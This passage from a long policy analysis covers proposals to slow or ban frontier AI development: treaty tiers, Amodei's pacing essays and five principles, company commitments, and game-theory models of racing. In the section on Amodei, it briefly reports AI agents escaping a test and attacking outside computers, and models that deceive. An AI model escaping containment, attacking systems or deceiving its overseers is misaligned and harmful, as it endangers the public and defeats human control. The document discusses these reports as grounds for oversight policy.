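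Evidence of a breach might be an unexplained demand for electricity, a hidden cluster of chips or a training method that is not on the approved list. Research is restricted because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100, the gap between the two training thresholds, in a little over four years. A run small enough to need no approval could then produce a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

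Someone also has to judge whether the conditions for lifting the ban have been met. The Statement on Superintelligence does not name anyone to certify a scientific consensus, or define how much public support is "strong". Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a record of success in solving alignment problems over several years, an established consensus on the methods and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades.

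### A convention first, protocols later

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, gives those decisions to named bodies. (The Council of Europe has a treaty with a similar name, but it concerns human rights, and each country can decide how it applies to private companies.)

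States would first sign a broad convention with a shared objective, some principles and a regular conference of its members. It would settle few of the hard questions, so that states could agree on it quickly. Binding duties would come in protocols that states negotiate and sign separately. The nine possible protocol topics include access to AI tools, sharing profits from AI and military use, so the Group of 77's demands would have a place in the same treaty system. But a frontier state could sign the safety protocol and ignore the one on sharing profits, unless negotiators tied the two together.

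The first protocol would cover catastrophic risks. Each state would promise not to allow, anywhere under its effective control, the development or use of AI that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. States would also have to enforce common standards and let inspectors in. What a developer may do depends on the risk:

| Tier | Risk to the world | Rule |
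|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Two | Manageable | A licence that meets common standards, such as outside testing and secure weights |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist |

A council of governments would decide where each tier begins, and a scientific commission would estimate how risky each type of system is. An agency would set the licensing standards and check whether states follow them. The joint laboratory would do the work in tier three, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

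Suppose the council set the tier-four threshold at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, a limit that Cass-Beggs and colleagues report for severe core damage in nuclear plants. If reasonable estimates for a planned model ranged from one in a million to one in a thousand, regulators following the proposed precautionary approach would use the highest, and nobody could build it. The developer could then try to produce evidence that narrows the range. This approach makes the developer bear the consequences of uncertainty, but it also gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable.

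How much the ban covered would depend on the evidence. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few models would go beyond tier two. If AI advanced quickly without reliable methods of control, many of the most capable systems would be confined to the joint laboratory, and even the laboratory would not build the most powerful ones. Because no competitor would be allowed to overtake it, this laboratory could wait, unlike the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose.

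Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that much of the technology for monitoring computing power worldwide is not ready, and that they do not yet know how to persuade states to accept the limits. A further weakness of their two-stage design is that a government could sign the convention, attend its conferences for ten years and never sign a protocol.

### The case for a ban

A prohibition is easy to settle on because it stands out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, meaning one that people expect each other to choose even if they cannot agree on anything more complicated. "No AI may launch nuclear weapons" is a natural place to stop, whereas if the limit is 10²⁴ operations, someone is likely to ask for 2 × 10²⁴. The advantage is therefore greatest for bans on uses, and it shrinks when a ban on superintelligence is written as a numerical limit.

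A ban also gives every state the same duty, so nobody has to negotiate quotas, but it burdens some states more than others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, while a country with no AI industry would have no programme to close.

Voters can understand a ban without knowing what a safety case is, and people who agree on little else can support it, as the signatures of Bannon and Prince Harry show, though polls are a better guide to how many people agree. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six dangers, ranging from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up independently at all six of their workshops. That is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are probably more willing than most to support them.

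### Vague terms, lost benefits and cheating

Critics object that many of the proposed lines are too vague to serve as limits. Those in the Beijing text depend heavily on how one interprets "unduly" and "substantially." UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance in 2021, but a 2019 study that Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite had already found AI surveillance tools in use in at least 75 countries. Nobody has had to decide which of those tools the recommendation rules out.

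The organisers of the Global Call reply that experts can make the terms precise later, starting from the danger thresholds that companies already publish. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) adds that records of real incidents can help regulators refine and enforce the lines. This answer works well for self-replication, if testers can measure it, but less well for "power and influence", where people disagree about how much is too much.

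Banning one use of a model sacrifices little because the model remains available for everything else, but banning superintelligence could delay cures and economic growth for decades. Pacing would sacrifice less than such a ban. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies giving up the rest. Many experts think the chance is lower. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

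A ban also tempts governments to cheat, and the temptation grows the better others comply, as in a cartel. But it depends too on what the cheat expects to end up with. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 100 and one that nobody controls at −1,000, both compared with keeping the ban. If it expects no penalty, it expects to gain from cheating only if it is more than about 91% sure of keeping control (1,000 ÷ 1,100). A government that is 95% sure expects to gain 45, and one that is 85% sure expects to lose 65. So a ban on superintelligence may hold among governments that fear losing control of it, but fail because one government is confident of keeping control. A ban on AI cyberweapons has less of this protection, since a state that secretly keeps such a weapon will usually expect to control it.

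Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would also mean tracking chips and watching researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think it is smaller than the danger of letting a handful of people control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) raises the most practical doubt, that rapid global agreement may become politically possible only after a crisis. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and having the full text of an agreement ready for when governments want one. This preparation is sensible if the world survives the crisis, but it does not help if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

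### Who has to stop first

On this view, the public good is the absence of certain systems and uses. Everyone supplies it by holding back, but only a few countries could make much progress towards superintelligence if they didn't. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. The Global Call's organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty as a success for middle powers, and it went ahead without the largest military powers. A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would leave out the countries most able to build what it forbids.

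Governments could start with a joint ministerial statement that opens treaty negotiations, one of the steps the organisers proposed for 2026. The list of signatories would be public. Governments could also turn the existing understanding between the United States and China on nuclear weapons into a treaty, which would not require either country to give up a commercial product.

Breaches of that understanding would be very hard to detect, because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command systems. A ban on large training runs is easier to verify as long as training needs thousands of expensive chips, but it becomes harder to verify as efficiency improves.

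The Beijing signatories, and later the Venice group, proposed loss of market access as a penalty. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then let members disrupt a forbidden project by other means. A small country might well give in to that threat, but carrying it out against the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers.

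## The view that leading companies and their home governments should move first

Some people think the companies that can train the most capable models, and the governments with legal power over them, should act first, and they expect the rules to spread from there. Only a handful of companies can train these models, and they could start working more carefully now, without a treaty. A worldwide ban, by contrast, would need the United States and China, and neither government has offered to sign one.

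The moral case is that those who create a danger should be the first to reduce it. There is also a practical case. In the earlier example of two countries that develop AI and eight that only share the risk, safer work by the two was worth 6 to every country, without the eight having to do anything. Small groups also cooperate more easily, according to Olson's theory, because their members can notice what the others do. Even in a small group, though, one careless developer could endanger everyone.

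### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society might need "the option to buy time", according to the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the signatories wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow the whole frontier. Their one request was for Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people deliberately slow automated AI development in every company and country at once.

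The letter's signatories asked for a means of slowing AI research and left the decision to use it for later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, as wanting only a temporary slowdown, to a rate "much faster than even today's rate". People who wanted very different speeds could therefore sign the same text, which helps to explain its reach.

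The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories' employers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Many signatories were senior, including OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

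### What Amodei would do with the time

In June, Amodei asked for binding national law. He wanted frontier models to be rigorously tested, as cars, aircraft and drugs are, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and argued that the companies must slow down.

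Two developments had persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A swarm of AI agents had also escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked outside computers, one of several break-ins by AI models that year. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could turn the internet into one large botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

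He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spend the time on alignment. Without that work, a slowdown would only postpone the same risk.

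Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, roughly as if they were employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some kinds of agreement are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

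Amodei did not propose halting AI development, which he considers infeasible. He also considers a halt undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. He believes developers can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that Congress might pass. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes through its principles one by one:

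1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks every time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
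3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** No company may let AI improve itself without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes well beyond ordinary product safety. A drug harms nobody while it sits in the manufacturer's laboratory, but an AI model could escape, or a thief could copy it, before the company sells it. Regulators who examined only finished products would be too late to prevent this. Amodei adds that officials should follow a well-defined procedure when they block a model, so that their decisions are not arbitrary or secret.

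For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to develop the next one. If a company finished a new model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would require its researchers to keep using the old model until 30 April, and they could spend those weeks testing the new one. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

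The delay may be shorter than the one or two years Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, and they leave out another benefit of waiting, which is that testers may catch a treacherous AI model before it helps design its successor. Even so, the fourth principle is unlikely to delay superintelligence long enough without the fifth, which is the vaguest on the list.

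Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add the condition that the public must have been using a model for at least 90 days before it helps to build another. Outsiders would then find faults that the company had missed. But the condition could conflict with the second principle. If a model is too dangerous to release, Patel's rule would also bar it from research. That might be sensible, but it would give the company a strong reason to release the model anyway.

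### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. It let in evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. It has postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January, giving it at least six more weeks to work on security and alignment.

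Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports two further measures. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.

These measures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. The measures do not slow any other company. The day before Amodei's essay came out, Google DeepMind attributed some of its latest progress to using AI to help build AI. Anthropic also wrote the rules itself, so it can shorten the 14 days at any time.

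### Who agreed and who refused

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

By the end of November, company leaders were recommending different policies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and wanted each company to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft saw "no path forward without regulation". A waiting period, a ceiling on intelligence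 and a global pact are compatible in principle, but Congress would need a single bill, and each company can support the general idea while opposing the clause that would hurt it.

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, mainly because he does not want to risk the American lead. On 29 September the companies got a voluntary accord from the White House, in which six firms promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws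 and no real enforcement.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects Trump to veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a law before 2029 would probably need many Republican votes.

### Why start with national law

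American states have acted while Congress has not. On 3 September, the five main sponsors of frontier-AI laws passed in New York, Illinois and California asked developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They turned to the companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond, but they said the framework should not replace state, federal or international action.

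Those laws mostly require openness. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws limits how fast a company may advance. Amodei therefore wants a federal law as well. He describes it as "a floor rather than a ceiling", which states could exceed in most areas.

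The great advantage of national law is that governments can already enforce it. They can send inspectors into a company, make its executives testify and take it to court. National law also makes a government's promises abroad more believable. If the United States promised China that no American company would train a certain kind of model, China would have more reason to believe it if American law prohibited that training.

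Other dangerous technologies give some support to this order, as the American record in three fields suggests.

| Field | Early American law | International step | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | Codex Alimentarius Commission (food standards), 1963 | 57 |
| Aviation | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Chicago Convention, 1944 | 18 |
| Nuclear energy | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 11 |

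The pattern has exceptions. European states signed an air navigation convention in Paris in 1919, before the United States had a federal aviation law. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants came only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Such delays are worrying for anyone who shares Amodei's timetable, in which a serious disaster could be possible within a year. National standards also spread partly because foreign officials could turn away an unsafe aircraft or a bad shipment of meat, whereas an AI model can be downloaded from abroad without passing through customs.

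A purely American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei proposes combining it with stricter controls on chips, a ban on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against the theft of models. The third step of his plan depends on Beijing cooperating on safety, which is uncertain if Washington takes these measures.

### Rules that big companies can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulated industry or its largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks argued that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies building many small custom models cannot. Outside the administration, Trent (2026) raised the same suspicion in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that the word "frontier" sounds like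 statesmanship "and functions like a moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out.

One reply is to exempt small firms. Lawfare notes that legislators have tried to do this by applying the rules only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups answer that the rules still burden them. Safety advocates object that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. A higher threshold would protect more startups but also exempt more of these models, so no exemption based on revenue will satisfy both groups.

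The five principles would not burden Anthropic equally. Embedded evaluators would burden it little, because it already has them and its rivals would have to catch up. A waiting period would hurt the company with the best model most, because it would have the most useful model to set aside. The government's power to block training could hurt Anthropic more than any startup. This suggests that the plan is more than a way to protect Anthropic from competitors. But a limit on the whole industry's pace would also make the leader harder to overtake, and Anthropic, which went public less than two weeks before the November essay, has a great deal to gain from staying ahead.

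### Why not simply stop?

If these companies believe they are moving too fast, they could slow down without being told to. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 was more accurate, and that the driver should stop. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

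The companies reply that one developer gains little by stopping alone, since the others would soon pass it. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull the others towards better habits, which he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, accepts that this happens. But he objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company which stays ahead to set an example also pushes the others to develop AI faster.

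Competition explains why Anthropic does not halt, but it explains less well why the companies have no joint agreement, since the four largest said on the same day that they wanted to slow down. Competition law may be part of the reason, because it restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support. If so, the state sponsors were asking for something the companies could not safely do alone, and a useful early step for Congress would be to permit it. But the law does not stop a single company from announcing a 60-day wait, and Anthropic chose a 14-day wait.

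### Who decides, and who pays the inspectors?

Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to an industry designing its own oversight, using embedded evaluators as an example. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company can ask for documents but cannot force the company to provide them.

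Paying evaluators is a further difficulty. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. But if the company's investors fund matching salaries, the evaluators depend on the company they are judging. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

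Amodei concedes part of the problem in a line about Anthropic's own safety reports, quoted in Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026): "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He gives this as his reason for letting outsiders in. Under Anthropic's terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's staff can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic may require narrow redactions.

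Amodei's November essay partly addresses Karpf's criticism of the September one. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that one defecting company would be enough to put the public at risk. He would also give the government the final decision on dangerous models. It remains unclear who would pay the evaluators, and the public has no more direct a role in setting the pace than before.

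### When everyone is responsible

Blomquist and colleagues warned that those in charge can feel less bound by a duty that everyone shares, and the July letter shows how. Employees of the companies building the technology asked one government to support an effort by other governments. No company had to do anything by any date, and if the effort never began, each of them could blame someone else. The term "global public good" has the same drawback when a speaker uses it to mean that all countries must contribute.

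Supporters of this view reply that a few actors can have a duty to provide a benefit that everyone shares. The state sponsors wrote that the developers have the technical expertise and "the moral responsibility" to act. Liability law can attach a financial cost to that responsibility. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law. Mowshowitz agrees, but neither thinks lawsuits are enough. A court can make a company pay only after an accident, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

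### A short list of suppliers

Supporters of this view share the Venice group's goal of a world without an AI catastrophe, and they want time to secure it. They look to a few developers and the governments that can regulate them, starting with the US government, to supply both. This makes the view easier to act on than any that requires 190 countries to sign an agreement, but it also lets the US government block the first move.

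Within weeks, each developer could admit evaluators and announce a waiting period before its researchers use a new model, and anyone could see whether it had done so. Congress could pass a testing law during 2027. An evaluator with access to a company's records should be able to tell whether researchers had used the model on day ten of a 14-day wait. It would be much harder to tell whether the whole industry was advancing faster than a law allowed.

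Today, a company that breaks its own promise loses some reputation and perhaps some recruits. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Blocking a model would be a far heavier penalty, because a company that could not use or sell its best model for six months might lose its place at the frontier. A Chinese developer would face no such penalty unless its own government imposed one.

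## Whether restraint pays each developer and state

A developer that cannot count on anyone to punish its rivals for racing must decide whether holding back is still worthwhile. That depends largely on how its own precautions combine with everyone else's, which varies by safety task.

### One careless developer out of five

Avoiding a catastrophe is close to a weakest-link good, while research findings resemble a best-shot good and common standards a sum of efforts. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, which skimps on testing, has a 20% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 77%, so the overall risk is about 23%.

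| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| The four careful developers become perfectly safe | 20% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 14% |
| The careless developer matches the others at 1% | 5% |

Eliminating the risk from the four careful developers lowers the total risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, while bringing the fifth up to their ordinary standard lowers it by 18. A careful developer may therefore do more good by sharing its tests with the careless one than by improving them.

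The fit with a strict minimum rule isn't exact, since under that rule the four could not have removed even those 3 points. If all five were at 1%, each would contribute equally to the danger, safety would behave like a sum, and the temptation to free-ride would return.

### When racing alone stops paying

Consider two developers, or two states, that can each restrain or race. Leaving catastrophe aside, each side's payoff might look like this:

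| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 more by racing than by showing restraint, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint.

Now suppose that if anyone races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p. It is worth −6 to each side, in place of whatever that side would have earned. A side that races alone can then expect

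4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

The same calculation gives −6p to a side that restrains while the other races, and 1 − 7p to each if both race.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | −6p |
| **Race** | 4 − 10p | 1 − 7p |

If a rival restrains itself, racing is the better choice only when 4 − 10p is more than 3, which means p is below 10%. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold, but above it the game becomes a stag hunt, in which neither side gains by breaking mutual restraint. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have both expressed preferences that fit a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

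Racing is still better by 1 − p when the rival also races. The −6 cancels out of that comparison, as −6,000 would, because the catastrophe is just as likely with one racer as with two and harms both players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a more elaborate model, where players race "as if the risk were not there", however large the catastrophe.

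Above 10%, each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other. Let q be the probability it gives to the other side restraining. Restraint pays if

3q − 6p(1 − q) > (4 − 10p)q + (1 − 7p)(1 − q)

Collecting terms gives q(10p − 1) > (1 − q)(1 − p), and so

q > (1 − p) / (9p)

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Trust needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
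| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

Agreement on the risk and trust in the other side can partly substitute for each other. Two governments that both put the risk at 30% could rationally hold back even if each thought the other would probably cheat. At 12%, each would need to be 81% sure that the other would hold back, and below 10% no amount of trust is enough. A joint scientific assessment that raised both governments' estimates of the risk from 15% to 30% would therefore do as much for restraint as an inspection scheme that raised their trust from 26% to 63%.

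### How much depends on the assumed values

Nobody has measured these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the numbers in such tables deserve little weight beyond their order. The switch from one game to the other is fairly robust, but the 10% and 44% figures depend on the exact payoffs.

| Change to the game | Racing alone stops paying at | Trust needed at p = 20% |
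|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 44% |
| Catastrophe is worth −96, not −6 | 1% | 4% |
| Racing alone is worth 8, not 4 | 36% | No amount is enough |
| Restraining alone is worth −5, not 0 | 10% | 83% |

A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the general rule. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the switch from racing to restraint comes at a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it is 99 times as bad, the switch comes at 1%. In the game above, a lone racer stands to gain 1 or lose 9 relative to mutual restraint, so the two calculations agree.

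Many arguments for racing are about how terrible it would be to come second, which is the 0 in the table. The post also points out that making this outcome worse never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It can, however, nearly double the trust that restraint requires.

Another assumption of the game is that a second racer adds no danger. This fits a contest in which the first superintelligence determines the whole outcome. But if each racer's models are a separate hazard, as with the five developers, two racers, each with risk p, create a combined risk of 1 − (1 − p)². If p is above one in seven, a racer then does better to hold back even when its rival races. A state worried mainly about accidents and misuse therefore has more reason to hold back alone than one worried about who gets to superintelligence first.

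It also matters whether p covers a year or the whole race. A risk of 5% a year adds up to 23% over five years, so a risk that looks well below the switch when measured annually may be above it over the whole race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds such cumulative dangers to a model of the race between the US and China and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

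### Skimping on safety to finish first

Later modellers often start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

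Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.) Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

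| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility between teams and a larger number of teams both increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of their own and each other's progress can increase it too, because it gives a team that knows it is weak a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind a reason to cut corners.

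Adding teams can lower the risk when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak, reckless team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The model's main limitation is that it treats losing to a hated rival as equal to a disaster, since both are worth 0 when e = 1. It therefore can't represent a government that hates its rival but would still much rather come second than go extinct.

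### What could change a company's choice

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the same kind of reasoning to companies while working at OpenAI. Their condition for cooperating is the inequality above with variables in place of numbers, and they treat each variable as something that could be changed to make cooperation more likely.

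| Factor | In the game above | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher q | Openness about plans |
| Shared upside | More than 3 if both restrain | Customers who pay extra for safety |
| Low exposure | More than 0 for restraining alone | Customers who stay with the careful company |
| Low advantage | Less than 4 for racing alone | Fines |
| Shared downside | Less than 1 if both race | Liability for harm |

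They ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers have already made carelessness expensive. The game supports this, because if racing itself carried a penalty of 1, restraint would be the better choice at any positive p, whatever the other side did.

It is less clear whether an industry can impose such a penalty on itself. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, the nuclear operators' institute (which inspects plants) and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it.

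### Models of rival states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same switch in a race between two countries. It assumes exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. A country that accelerates is more likely to be first but exposes both to a shared loss. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then gains it 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. If the shared loss is 10, less than this gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is 25, they can cooperate.

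Fear of retaliation does less to prevent cheating in an AI race than in most repeated dealings, because the race ends when someone wins. Abraham and colleagues show that restraint is easier to sustain when success in any one round is unlikely and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Agreements therefore become more fragile as the end of the race approaches, which is when they matter most.

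Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe be far worse than defeat and allow one state to be ahead. A state can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. When the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is fairly sure to win, their formulas give two evenly matched states these choices:

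| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause regardless |

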